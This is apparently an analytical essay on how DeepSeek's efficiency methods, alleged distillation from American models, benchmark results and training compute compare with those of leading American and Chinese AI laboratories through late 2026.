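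The number of exchanges grew during the year. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) attributes more than 12.1 million exchanges to DeepSeek over 14 days in July. For May to July, it attributes more than 23 million to Moonshot and more than 151 million to Alibaba. It also says that DeepSeek and Moonshot secretly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and returned Claude's answers. Some of the exchanges may therefore have served customers without becoming training data.

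Anthropic can see its own traffic, and says it traced accounts to particular companies through network addresses and other records. But it competes with the companies it accuses, and it supports American limits on chip exports, which it says these findings justify. OpenAI has made similar accusations. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported that a White House memo in April described industrial-scale campaigns by foreign companies.

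TechInformed reported in February that none of the three companies had responded publicly. The Chinese embassy called the White House's claim "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. After Anthropic accused Alibaba in June, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), a report for the Chinese newspaper Global Times, quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime. Tian said that the whole industry uses distillation and that Anthropic wanted to hold back Chinese competitors. Anthropic agrees that distillation is legitimate and distinguishes it from covert use of a rival's model, so Tian's reply doesn't settle whether the companies did what Anthropic alleges.

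The most direct accusation against R1 comes from three American agencies. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) states that DeepSeek has distilled American models since at least late 2024 to train V3 and R1. It calls the $5.6 million figure for V3 misleading because the figure excludes the cost of acquiring the distilled data. But at least eight of the twelve models it lists as sources, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, came out after R1's release in January 2025, so they could have contributed only to later versions of DeepSeek's models. GPT-4 and GPT-4o are old enough to have contributed to the original V3 and R1.

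*DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that V3 may have learned indirectly from OpenAI's models, because some of the web pages in its pretraining data contained many answers written by them. DeepSeek says that it did not include such material intentionally. To check whether reinforcement learning depends on this kind of exposure, the team applied it to Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba had released before OpenAI introduced o1. The resulting model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's instruction-tuned version. So a model can learn to reason through reinforcement learning without having seen a reasoning model's answers. The test doesn't show how well R1-Zero would have done if its base model had never seen OpenAI's answers.

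If each exchange contained 10,000 tokens, as Epoch AI assumes for MiniMax, the 150,000 exchanges in the February accusation total 1.5 billion tokens, or about 0.01% of V3's pretraining data. That is far too little to replace pretraining, but it could help in post-training, where the models distilled from R1 needed only 4 billion tokens. Under the same assumption, the exchanges alleged for July 2026 total about 120 billion tokens, thirty times as much as those models were trained on.

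The July allegation therefore matters more for DeepSeek's recent progress than for R1. DeepSeek released its updated V4 models and V4.1-Flash between the end of July and September, and credited V4.1-Flash's post-training gains to its own training tasks. Anthropic doesn't say which model DeepSeek trained on the data. If Claude's answers contributed to the rise in DeepSeek's agent scores, DeepSeek's own reinforcement learning accounts for less of that rise, and other developers should expect smaller gains from the published recipe alone.

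DeepSeek's architecture saves computing resources even if all the accusations are true. Mixture of experts, 8-bit arithmetic and compressed attention reduce the resources needed to process a token, whether a person or a model wrote the text, and other teams have measured some of these savings in their own models. The comparison with o1 and its successors would change, however, because part of the work behind DeepSeek's scores would have run on its rivals' chips. Dividing the scores by DeepSeek's own compute would therefore overstate how efficient its methods are.

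Followers also can't distil a model that they can't use. Anthropic says it has seen no attempts to distil Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, neither of which is open to the general public. Epoch AI expects that leading companies could keep their strongest models to themselves or to selected customers to prevent distillation. Withholding a model means giving up sales, which limits how long a company will want to delay its release. In the meantime, the company can distil the model into its own smaller products, while rivals can learn only from the models it has already released.

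## How models built by scaling up the recipe compare with the frontier

DeepSeek has built larger and newer models using later versions of R1's methods. By DeepSeek's own estimate, V4-Pro was three to six months behind the frontier when it came out in April 2026. US government testers estimated the gap at about eight months. In September, the smaller V4.1-Flash matched leading closed models on several agent benchmarks but fell well short on harder ones.

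### What DeepSeek kept from R1

DeepSeek has changed its recipe a good deal since R1, as its reports on V4 and V4.1-Flash show.

| Method in V3 and R1 | V4 (April 2026) | V4.1-Flash (September 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Many small experts and a shared one | Kept, with minor changes | Kept, with separate load balancing for text and images |
| Multi-head latent attention (MLA) | Replaced by two kinds of compressed attention | Replaced by one kind, with a cache that layers share |
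| FP8 training | Kept, with 4-bit expert weights added in post-training | 4-bit cache added |
| Multi-token prediction | Kept unchanged | Left out of the main model's pretraining |
| GRPO | Kept for training specialists | Kept |
| Reinforcement learning on many kinds of task at once | Replaced by distillation from more than ten specialists | Replaced by distillation from more than 40 teachers |

Of R1's efficiency techniques, mixture of experts has changed least. In V4, DeepSeek extended it to the first few layers, where V3 had ordinary feed-forward networks. Those layers picked experts by a fixed rule based on the token itself, but V4.1-Flash went back to the standard design throughout.

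DeepSeek originally used multi-token prediction to improve what a model learned in pretraining, but it trained V4.1-Flash's main model without it. DeepSeek later trained a separate module called DSpark, which drafts several tokens for the main model to check at once. DSpark speeds up generation, but it was added too late to improve what the main model learned in pretraining.

DeepSeek's newer models also use methods that R1 did not. V4 uses a newer algorithm, Muon, to adjust its parameters during training, and DeepSeek says this makes learning faster and more stable. V4.1-Flash has a lookup memory called Engram, which adds 196 billion parameters to the 552 billion in the rest of the model. If one of these models reached the frontier, R1's original techniques would therefore be only part of the reason.

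### V4-Pro against the models of early 2026

DeepSeek compared V4-Pro with the leading closed models on 22 benchmarks, with every model set to reason at length. These seven show the range of results.

| Benchmark | What it tests | V4-Pro | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codeforces | Competitive programming (rating) | 3,206 | 3,168 | 3,052 | – |
| Apex Shortlist | Hard competition mathematics (%) | 90.2 | 78.1 | 89.1 | 85.9 |
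| Apex | Very hard competition mathematics (%) | 38.3 | 54.1 | 60.9 | 34.5 |
| SimpleQA Verified | Short factual questions (%) | 57.9 | 45.3 | 75.6 | 46.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions in many fields (%) | 37.7 | 39.8 | 44.4 | 40.0 |
| Terminal Bench 2.0 | Tasks on a command line (%) | 67.9 | 75.1 | 68.5 | 65.4 |
| GDPval-AA | Professional work (rating) | 1,554 | 1,674 | 1,314 | 1,619 |

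V4-Pro had the highest score of the four models on only three of the 22 tests: the first two in the table and LiveCodeBench, a programming test. One-on-one, it did best against Gemini 3.1 Pro, with 11 wins, nine losses and a tie. Against Opus 4.6 it won eight and lost 13, and against GPT-5.4 it won six, lost ten and tied one.

DeepSeek based its estimate that V4-Pro trails the frontier by three to six months on reasoning benchmarks. V4-Pro did better on them than GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Pro but slightly worse than their successors, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. A test on DeepSeek's own engineering work suggests a similar position. V4-Pro completed 67% of 30 coding tasks, against 47% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 70% for Claude Opus 4.5, the predecessor of Opus 4.6. The three-point gap between V4-Pro and Opus 4.5 is a difference of one task, so the two were about level.

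V4-Pro reached the frontier in a few areas. One was formal mathematics, in which a program checks every step of a proof. Using a large amount of computation at test time, DeepSeek's system scored 120 out of 120 on the 2025 Putnam, a very hard undergraduate competition, matching the best known result. Another was office work in Chinese. In a blind comparison with Opus 4.6 on 30 professional tasks, human graders rated V4-Pro better or tied 63% of the time. DeepSeek chose the tasks, and they suit a Chinese company's strengths, but they are closer to real work than most benchmarks.

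V4-Flash is better evidence than V4-Pro that reaching a given level of capability now takes less compute. DeepSeek reports that V4-Flash, at its highest effort setting, reasoned about as well as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. Its pretraining took less compute than that of V3, the base model for R1, so a run of roughly that size was enough in April 2026 to match leading closed models of late 2025 on reasoning.

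### What independent testers found

A developer can easily make its model look better than it is by picking the benchmarks for its own report. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), a US government body, tested V4-Pro on nine benchmarks it had committed to in advance, and concluded that the model was about as capable as GPT-5, which had come out eight months earlier.

To combine the benchmarks, CAISI borrowed a method that examiners use to compare students who have sat different papers. It assumes that model i solves task j with probability

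p = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(δ_j − θ_i)),

where θ_i is the model's ability and δ_j is the task's difficulty. A computer finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. CAISI then puts the abilities on a scale where 400 points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. V4-Pro scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that V4-Pro has an even chance of solving, Opus 4.6 should therefore succeed about 76% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%.

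In July, CAISI also tested GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. The next table combines results from CAISI's V4-Pro evaluation and its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026).

| Benchmark | What it tests | V4-Pro | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract puzzles (%) | 46 | – | 63 | 79 |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language (%) | 44 | 42 | 60 | 78 |
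| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Computer-security challenges (%) | 32 | 39 | 46 | 71 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing real software (%) | 74 | 75 | 79 | 81 |
| FrontierScience | Olympiad-level science (%) | 74 | 75 | 72 | 79 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science (%) | 90 | 91 | 91 | 96 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics (%) | 97 | 99 | 92 | 100 |

The differences are small on the last four tests, and V4-Pro beat Opus 4.6 on two of them. Nearly all of the lag comes from the first three. ARC-AGI-2 and PortBench use tasks that CAISI or the test's makers keep private, so developers can't train on them, deliberately or by accident, which is a good reason to trust them more than public tests. Privacy can't fully explain the lag, though, because the security challenges are public and V4-Pro did badly on those too. DeepSeek's report left out the kinds of task on which V4-Pro was weakest.

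CAISI's figure also has weaknesses. The estimate weights five fields equally, including abstract puzzles and computer security, but a user who cares mainly about mathematics would see almost no lag. CAISI also limits how many tokens an agent can use, which may be why V4-Pro scored 74% on SWE-bench Verified in its tests and 81% in DeepSeek's. CAISI acknowledges that its scores on that benchmark tend to be lower than other testers'. It is also part of a government that competes with China over AI. According to NIST, the federal institute that houses CAISI, the president's AI plan directs CAISI to evaluate Chinese models. But CAISI ran V4-Pro on its own servers from the published weights and reproduced DeepSeek's score on GPQA, which makes a faulty setup unlikely.

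DeepSeek's own estimate is also closer to CAISI's eight months than CAISI's reading of its benchmarks suggests. CAISI reads them as putting V4-Pro level with models two months old, but DeepSeek claimed only that the model was three to six months behind the frontier. Eight months is still the better estimate for the model as a whole, because DeepSeek's covers only reasoning.

### V4.1-Flash on easier and harder tests

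DeepSeek's case looked stronger in September. DeepSeek compared V4.1-Flash with the closed models Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and with two larger open models, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.3. GLM-5.3's score on Humanity's Last Exam covers only the text questions.

| Benchmark | What it tests | V4.1-Flash | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.3 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Tasks on a command line | 90.6 | 88.3 | 88.2 | 88.8 | 89.1 |
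| DeepSWE | Software engineering | 74.2 | 67.5 | 66.9 | 73.0 | 74.0 |
| AutomationBench | Automating office work | 54.8 | 46.7 | 48.8 | 45.8 | 50.3 |
| Agents' Last Exam | General agent tasks | 31.8 | 27.6 | 28.5 | 26.7 | 28.6 |
| Terminal-Bench 3.0 | Harder command-line tasks | 30.0 | 17.7 | 28.3 | 34.4 | 43.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Expert science tasks on a command line | 31.2 | 12.6 | 37.9 | 39.9 | 51.8 |
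| ProgramBench | Rebuilding whole programs | 20.3 | 17.5 | 19.0 | 23.0 | 37.0 |
| ExploitGym | Turning security flaws into attacks | 15.3 | – | 15.0 | 33.7 | 22.1 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions | 36.8 | 43.5 | 42.0 | 44.5 | 56.3 |

V4.1-Flash leads on the first four tests. Its leads on AutomationBench and Agents' Last Exam are at least three points, but those on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and DeepSWE are too small to mean much. DeepSeek ran Terminal-Bench 2.1 with its own harness, and the score fell to 88.0 with Anthropic's harness and 84.1 with OpenAI's. On DeepSWE, V4.1-Flash leads Opus 5 by 0.2 points, and that lead would also disappear with any of the other harnesses DeepSeek tried.

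The three versions of Terminal-Bench are the most informative part of the table, because the open models are about level with Opus 5 on the oldest version but far behind on the newest. V4.1-Flash is 1.5 points ahead of Opus 5 on version 2.1, 13 points behind on version 3.0, and 21 points behind on version 4.0. Kimi K3 goes from one point behind on the oldest version to 39 points behind on the newest.

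One reason is that all five models score close to 90% on version 2.1, which leaves little room for a better model to score higher. Another may be that developers had longer to build training tasks resembling the older versions. DeepSeek's explanation for version 4.0 is that the tasks require expert knowledge of a scientific field, and its compact model has less of that knowledge than much larger models. That fits V4.1-Flash's low score on Humanity's Last Exam. But making a model larger can't be enough on its own, because Kimi K3 is larger and did much worse on version 4.0.

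In DeepSeek's full comparison, V4.1-Flash trails Opus 5 on ten of the 15 benchmarks that list a score for both, and GPT-5.6 Sol on nine of 16. These results don't support the claim in the report's introduction that V4.1-Flash already matches closed frontier models on the vast majority of benchmarks. DeepSeek is more careful in the conclusion, saying that the model comes close to Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra in everyday use, but that a gap remains on the most difficult tasks and that similar benchmark scores don't amount to equal ability. It gives no scores for either Fable 5 or Astra.

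V4.1-Flash is the smallest model of its family, so it can't show how well the new architecture works at larger sizes. That requires results from V4.1-Pro, which DeepSeek had promised in September but did not appear to have released by early December 2026. 凤凰网's *期待已久的大的终于出现了* (2026), a November 8 post on a Chinese news site, claimed that DeepSeek had begun testing V4.1-Pro with some users. It cited a software developer's private test of 50 agent tasks, in which the August version of V4-Pro passed 24 and the service running under the V4-Pro name at the time of the post passed 32.

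This is weak evidence that V4.1-Pro was in use, and even weaker evidence that it was much better. DeepSeek had been sending requests for V4-Pro to V4.1-Flash since September 14, so the developer may have measured V4.1-Flash instead. The difference of eight tasks could also be partly due to chance. The release predicted in the post did not happen within a week.

### Kimi and GLM

Other Chinese companies have built large mixture-of-experts models. In November 2025, CAISI tested K2 Thinking, the reasoning version of Moonshot's Kimi K2, and found it the most capable Chinese model to date but behind the leading American ones.

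By April 2026, its successor K2.6 was beating the closed models on some tests. In DeepSeek's comparison of six models, it scored highest on SWE-Pro, a test of software repair, with 58.6% against 57.7% for GPT-5.4. It also came first on Humanity's Last Exam with tools. On most other benchmarks it trailed both V4-Pro and the best closed models.

Moonshot launched the larger K3 in July 2026. In a joint evaluation by CAISI and its British counterpart, K3 beat GLM-5.2 at attacking computer systems, setting a new high for models with downloadable weights. It still trailed the leading American models by a wide margin, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, and could not complete the hardest levels of ExploitBench, which tests whether models can build attacks on a web browser's code. The article suggests that distillation may explain the weakness. That would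 make sense if American models refuse many requests for such attacks, because a model trained on their answers would then see few examples.

GLM-5.2 gives a second measurement of the lag. Z.ai released it on June 16, 2026, and CAISI judged it about as capable as GPT-5.2, which was then six months old. In computer security it matched Opus 4.6, which was four months old. Z.ai had placed its coding ability between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but on PortBench it scored 19 points below Opus 4.8. As with V4-Pro, the developer's claim was more favourable than the result of a private test.

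CAISI measured what Z.ai's GLM-5.2 can do, not how it was built, and the K3 tests also measured only capability. The results therefore show how far well-resourced Chinese laboratories have come by combining published methods with their own, but they are only indirect evidence about DeepSeek's methods.

### Whether the lag has shrunk since R1

The available estimates use different tests and different standards, so they form only a rough series.

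| Model | Basis of the estimate | American models it matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| V3, December 2024 | Amodei's judgement | Models of early to mid-2024 | 7–10 months |
| R1, January 2025 | DeepSeek's launch benchmarks | o1 | About 6 weeks |
| V4-Pro, April 2026 | DeepSeek's reasoning benchmarks | Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 | 3–6 months |
| V4-Pro, April 2026 | US government tests | GPT-5 | About 8 months |
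| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | US government tests | GPT-5.2 | About 6 months |

DeepSeek's lag behind the frontier has barely changed since V3. It appears to have grown if measured from R1, which roughly tied with o1 on DeepSeek's benchmarks only about six weeks after the full version of o1 came out, though OpenAI had released a preview in September 2024. No later DeepSeek model has come as close across so broad a set of tests. But V3 is a more typical starting point, because R1 arrived during the brief crossover that Amodei described, when reinforcement learning for reasoning was new and cheap.

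Comparisons over longer periods also suggest that the gap has held steady. CAISI fitted trends to 35 models and found that the American frontier tends to lead the Chinese one by roughly eight months. Epoch AI compared models on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, and in April 2026 described the lag of open models as roughly constant. It also found that Chinese companies had not fallen far behind.

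The drop from eight months to six between CAISI's two reports could reflect real progress or a change of tests. The July assessment left out abstract reasoning, one of V4-Pro's weakest fields, and added a new security benchmark. Even with the same tests, two measurements of different companies' models wouldn't establish a trend.

A constant lag in months can mean a large difference in ability when the frontier moves fast. V4-Pro was eight months behind the frontier in CAISI's tests, and GPT-5.5 had about 14 times V4-Pro's odds of solving a given task. The lag is longer if we count American models that companies keep to themselves or offer only to selected customers. Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview scored 57.2% on ExploitBench in CAISI's July tests, compared with 40.7% for GPT-5.5 and 21.4% for GLM-5.2.

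The comparison is less certain for late 2026. V4.1-Flash matched Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on some agent tasks only weeks after their release, but was well behind them on others. DeepSeek admits a gap with Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra, but we have no measurement of its size.

Epoch AI thinks the lag has stayed steady because the difference in total compute between American and Chinese companies has not changed much. If so, DeepSeek's methods have not fully made up for its having fewer chips. They may well have kept the lag from growing, but the leaders were improving their own methods at the same time. Epoch expects the lag to narrow little over the next two or three years because of American export controls. It also quotes Tang Jie, the head of Z.ai, as saying that the gap may be widening.

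### What a low price shows

DeepSeek's clearest lead is in cost. The research firm Artificial Analysis tracks what it spends running each model through its benchmarks. This is more useful than price per token because some models need many more tokens than others. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek's new AI model is by far the cheapest of well-known models* (2026) reported the firm's cost figures for early August, along with scores on its Intelligence Index, which combines nine benchmarks.

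| Model | Average cost per test | Intelligence Index |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | $0.03 | 50 |
| Kimi K3 | $0.86 | 57 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $1.86 | 59 or more |
| Claude Fable 5 | $3.15 | 59 or more |

Artificial Analysis revises its index from time to time, so these scores shouldn't be compared with those from other dates. In the table, V4-Flash costs about a hundredth as much as Fable 5 and scores at least nine points lower. Its low cost comes mainly from DeepSeek's low token price. At $0.28 per million output tokens, three cents buys about 100,000. Kimi K3 scores higher than V4-Flash but costs 29 times as much, so Chinese open models aren't necessarily this cheap.

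Much of the cost difference from the American models disappears when models of similar ability are compared. CAISI compared V4-Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American model in ability and price, on tasks that both had solved. V4-Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, and its cost ranged from 53% lower to 41% higher. The savings are useful for customers but far smaller than a factor of a hundred.

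Price also depends on business decisions unrelated to a model's ability. In August, DeepSeek began charging half as much for the same models outside peak hours. As with R1 and o1 in 2025, a rival's higher price can include a large profit margin.

A cheaper model lets a user make more attempts for the same money, but these help only on tasks the model can sometimes do. The user still needs a stronger model for the rest. For the average cost of one GPT-5.6 Sol test, a user could run V4-Flash 62 times. V4-Flash solved 7% of Terminal-Bench 4.0 in DeepSeek's tests, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 40%. If each V4-Flash attempt had an independent 7% chance of success on every task, 62 attempts per task would solve 99% of them, provided that the user could recognise a correct result. If V4-Flash always solved the same 7% of tasks and never the rest, extra attempts would add nothing. The actual result lies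 between these two cases and varies with the type of work.

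## Which methods the leading laboratories use and how much compute they add

DeepSeek lags behind the frontier, perhaps because its methods do little for the best models, or because the leading laboratories use similar methods with more chips. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic keep the designs of their best models largely secret, so the clearest evidence comes from open-weight models from American and European developers.

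| Model | Parameters active per token | Attention | Low precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 17 of 400 billion | Grouped-query | 8-bit training |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | 5.1 of 117 billion | Grouped-query, half the layers local | 4-bit expert weights |
| Mistral Large 3 | 41 of 675 billion | MLA | 8-bit weights |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning (Nvidia) | 3 of 30 billion | Few attention layers, the rest Mamba | 4-bit weights |
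| Ergo (Amazon) | 55 of 1,100 billion | Grouped-query, most layers local | 4-bit expert weights |
| Gemini 1.5 and 2.5 (Google) | Sparse, sizes undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6 | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |

All five open models use a mixture of experts and low-precision numbers, but only Mistral's uses MLA.

### Borrowing and independent invention

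OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, seven months after R1. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), each layer has 128 experts and the router picks four. The model stores its expert weights in a 4-bit format that was already an industry standard, and DeepSeek used the same format for V4's experts eight months later. Each weight takes up 4.25 bits, including its share of a scaling factor. In a footnote, OpenAI also mentions clamping the SwiGLU function, a technique that DeepSeek later used against V4's loss spikes.

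OpenAI alternated full-attention layers with layers that attend only to the last 128 tokens, a pattern it had used in GPT-3 in 2020. This saves a lot of memory without MLA. With 16-bit numbers, the full-attention layers' cache takes about 37 kilobytes per token, compared with 70 for the much larger V3.

gpt-oss-120b was also efficient to train. OpenAI reports 2.1 million H100-hours, compared with about 2.9 million H800-hours for V3 and R1 together. With a seventh of R1's active parameters, it scored 80.1% on GPQA Diamond at its highest reasoning level, compared with 71.5% for R1, and 62.4% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 49.2%. If OpenAI's larger models supplied some of the training data, part of this efficiency came from them. Even so, OpenAI can't have been far behind DeepSeek in efficiency if it could build this model in mid-2025.

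Mistral borrowed the most openly from DeepSeek. The configuration it published for Large 3 in December 2025 follows V3's design, including MLA, but has half as many experts, each about twice as large.

Most layers of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 models replace attention with Mamba, which summarises earlier text in a fixed-size memory. Nvidia also pretrained the larger Nemotron 3 models partly in its own 4-bit format, a lower precision than the 8-bit pretraining in DeepSeek's reports. Nvidia's *Nemotron-3.5-Lightning*, a guide to running one of the smaller models, offers several ways to speed up generation by drafting tokens ahead, including DSpark, which DeepSeek also uses.

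Amazon's Ergo, released on December 1, 2026, mixes both approaches. *深拆 Amazon Ergo* (郑, 2026), an analysis for the Chinese technology site Leiphone, describes layers with one shared expert and 256 others, from which the router picks eight for each token. V3 has the same numbers and scores its experts with the same type of function, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. Inside each expert, however, Amazon uses a simpler function than SwiGLU and rescales the output before combining it with the others, so that an expert with unusually large outputs can't dominate. Ergo's attention resembles OpenAI's more than DeepSeek's, with three local layers for every layer that attends to the whole text. Amazon serves the model with DSpark and an adapted version of DeepGEMM, a library that DeepSeek published in 2025.

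Amazon's training recipe, which uses V3's expert layout, improved as predicted up to more than a trillion parameters. The company fitted a curve to the losses of a series of smaller models and used it to predict the loss of the full model. On code it predicted 0.1562 and measured 0.1559, and on documents it predicted 0.4311 and measured 0.4301.

郑 also reports that Ergo's base model was 19.6 times as efficient to train as Kimi K2's on code and 5.9 times as efficient on documents, measured by the compute needed to reach the same loss. Both models use a mixture of experts, so these ratios don't measure what experts contribute. K2 was also about 17 months older. Barnett takes from earlier research a rate at which the compute needed for a given level of performance falls threefold a year. If that rate holds, ordinary progress over 17 months would give a factor of 4.7, only slightly below the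 figure for documents. The much higher figure for code may mostly reflect Amazon's choice of training data for a model designed to write software.

### Adoption without the lead

Meta switched to these methods with far more money than DeepSeek and still fell behind. Its Llama 3 models were dense, but Llama 4, released in April 2025, uses a mixture of experts, and Meta trained it partly in 8-bit arithmetic. Training Llama 4 Maverick took about 2.4 million H100-hours, slightly less than DeepSeek V3's pretraining. The published version ranked 32nd on Chatbot Arena, although a variant tuned for conversation had briefly placed second.

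Meta intended a much larger model, Behemoth, to be the flagship of Llama 4. Training it with 288 billion active parameters on about 30 trillion tokens would have taken roughly 5 × 10^25 FLOP, five times as much as V4-Pro. Epoch AI notes that some of the smaller Llama 4 models learned from a much larger one while the larger model was still in training, which a company can't do by querying a rival's model. Epoch also cites reports that Meta discussed abandoning Behemoth in favour of a closed model.

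Llama 4 is only a partial test of DeepSeek's methods. Maverick sends each token to one shared expert and one of 128 others, so it lacks the flexibility that DeepSeek gets from combining many small experts, and it doesn't use MLA. Its weak results may also be due to its data or post-training. But it shows that a large budget, a mixture of experts and 8-bit training are not enough to produce a leading model.

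Results that Amazon (2026) published with Ergo suggest the same. On the company's private software engineering test, Ergo solved 65.4% of tasks and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra solved 4.1%, though both use mixture-of-experts designs and low precision. Mistral's Large 4 solved 39.4%. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 85.3%, so the other three models fell short of the frontier. Amazon ran the test itself on tasks from its own businesses, which may favour Ergo but can't explain Opus's large lead.

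Published methods seem to help a newcomer start quickly. Amazon unveiled Ergo only 11 months after assembling the team behind it (Faisal, 2026, *Amazon Unveils Ergo, Its First Open-Weights AI Model for Coding Agents*).

### What the closed laboratories have said

Google's technical reports on Gemini 1.5 (early 2024) and Gemini 2.5 (2025) describe the models as sparse mixtures of experts. Google can't have taken this design from DeepSeek V3, which came out after Gemini 1.5, and its own researchers had introduced mixtures of experts to large language networks in 2017. The reports don't give the number of experts or the type of attention, so Google may have adopted finer details from DeepSeek since.

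Executives were more willing to praise DeepSeek than to name a method they had taken from it. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told investors in January 2025 that DeepSeek had done several new things, which Meta was still studying and hoped to use. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in February that the work was impressive engineering but used known techniques. Sam Altman called R1 impressive for its price and said that OpenAI needed compute more than ever. All three had an interest in reassuring investors. Zuckerberg's remark is the most informative because he admitted that Meta, a richer company, could learn from DeepSeek.

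R1's training method was probably less new to the leading laboratories than its architecture was. Epoch AI reports a rumour that Anthropic had reproduced OpenAI's reasoning method within about two weeks of o1's announcement, months before R1 was released. If true, Anthropic would have learned little from R1 about how to start training a reasoning model, though it could still have learned how to do it more cheaply.

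Anthropic and OpenAI have published nothing comparable about the architecture of Claude or GPT-6, and the leading laboratories may well have methods that nobody else knows. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the non-profit evaluator METR, examined how much AI was speeding up research inside the company. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information and took out most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It said that it wanted to withhold information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The removed material may concern ways of organising research rather than the design of models, but Anthropic evidently thinks that its rivals would benefit from it.

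### How large the leading training runs are

The first useful figure for Claude's training compute came on December 4, 2026, when Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released that year had taken less than 10^26 FLOP to train (IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). He said that these included some models that had advanced the frontier, and that some had taken much less compute. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a thread on the discussion site LessWrong, adds that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other post-training.

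| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, August 2025 | about 2 × 10^24 | Published chip-hours, assuming 30% of peak speed |
| R1 with V3, January 2025 | about 3.5 × 10^24 | Published size, data and chip-hours |
| V4-Pro, April 2026 | about 10^25 | Published size and data, pretraining only |
| Most Claude models of 2026 | below 10^26 | Statement by an Anthropic co-founder |
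| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | 0.9 to 4.3 × 10^26 | Epoch AI's estimates of chips and days, assuming 30% of peak speed |
| Claude Fable 5.0, 2026 | 3 × 10^26 | Guess by an outside commentator |

The gap in training compute between V4-Pro and most Claude models is therefore less than about tenfold, and the gap in pretraining alone may be smaller because the Claude figure covers every stage of training. At V3's cost per operation, 10^26 FLOP would cost about $160 million, much more than DeepSeek spent on V3 but far less than the billions of dollars Amodei had expected leading training runs to cost.

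Anthropic's most capable models may be the exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, who guessed the figure for Fable 5.0 in backslashN's thread, points out that the Mythos and Fable models, and probably Opus 5.5, could have used more without contradicting the word "most". Nesov had earlier guessed 3 × 10^26 for the Opus 4 models and lowered that guess after McCandlish's statement, so the estimate for Fable could easily be several times too high as well. Nesov also guesses that Anthropic's next large model will take 1.5 × 10^27.

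McCandlish attributes much of the recent progress to better algorithms, and Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, although it can't see their data. The statement supports the case McCandlish was making for regulators to cover models trained with as little as 10^25 FLOP. But it is more credible because the proposal would bring more of Anthropic's own models under regulation, and because McCandlish accepted that disclosing the figure would help competitors.

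GPT-4.5 probably took at least as much compute to train as most of the 2026 Claude models, which are far more capable. This is good evidence for part of the sufficiency view, since a developer with excellent methods can apparently advance the frontier without a record-breaking training run. Such a developer may still need many chips, because the final run is a small part of what it spends.

### Total spending after R1

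In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI spent even more. If the two Chinese companies spent about the same amount, Anthropic spent more than twenty times as much as either. DeepSeek does not publish its total compute spending.

Most of the compute goes to experiments, even at MiniMax and Zhipu, which can read DeepSeek's papers and study the leaders' products. Epoch AI takes this as a sign that copying doesn't save a follower most of the compute needed for research. A team still has to find out which published methods work together on its own data and chips. In an earlier essay, Epoch warned that reasoning models might increase the compute needed for experiments, because developers may have to run many in parallel to find the right problems and reward models.

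The industry as a whole did not cut back after R1. In April 2025, three months after the market crash, Meta raised its planned investment for the year from $60–65 billion to $64–72 billion. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the AI computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Part of that growth comes from better chips. If a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much computation each year, the rate Barnett uses for training, spending on new capacity has still grown about 1.9-fold a year.

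This spending contradicts the prediction that investors acted on in January 2025, and it shows that developers didn't use the savings mainly to cut their budgets. It doesn't prove the reinvestment view, since companies also buy chips to serve their users. Together with McCandlish's figure, the spending suggests that at Anthropic much of the added compute went into research and serving customers rather than ever larger final runs.

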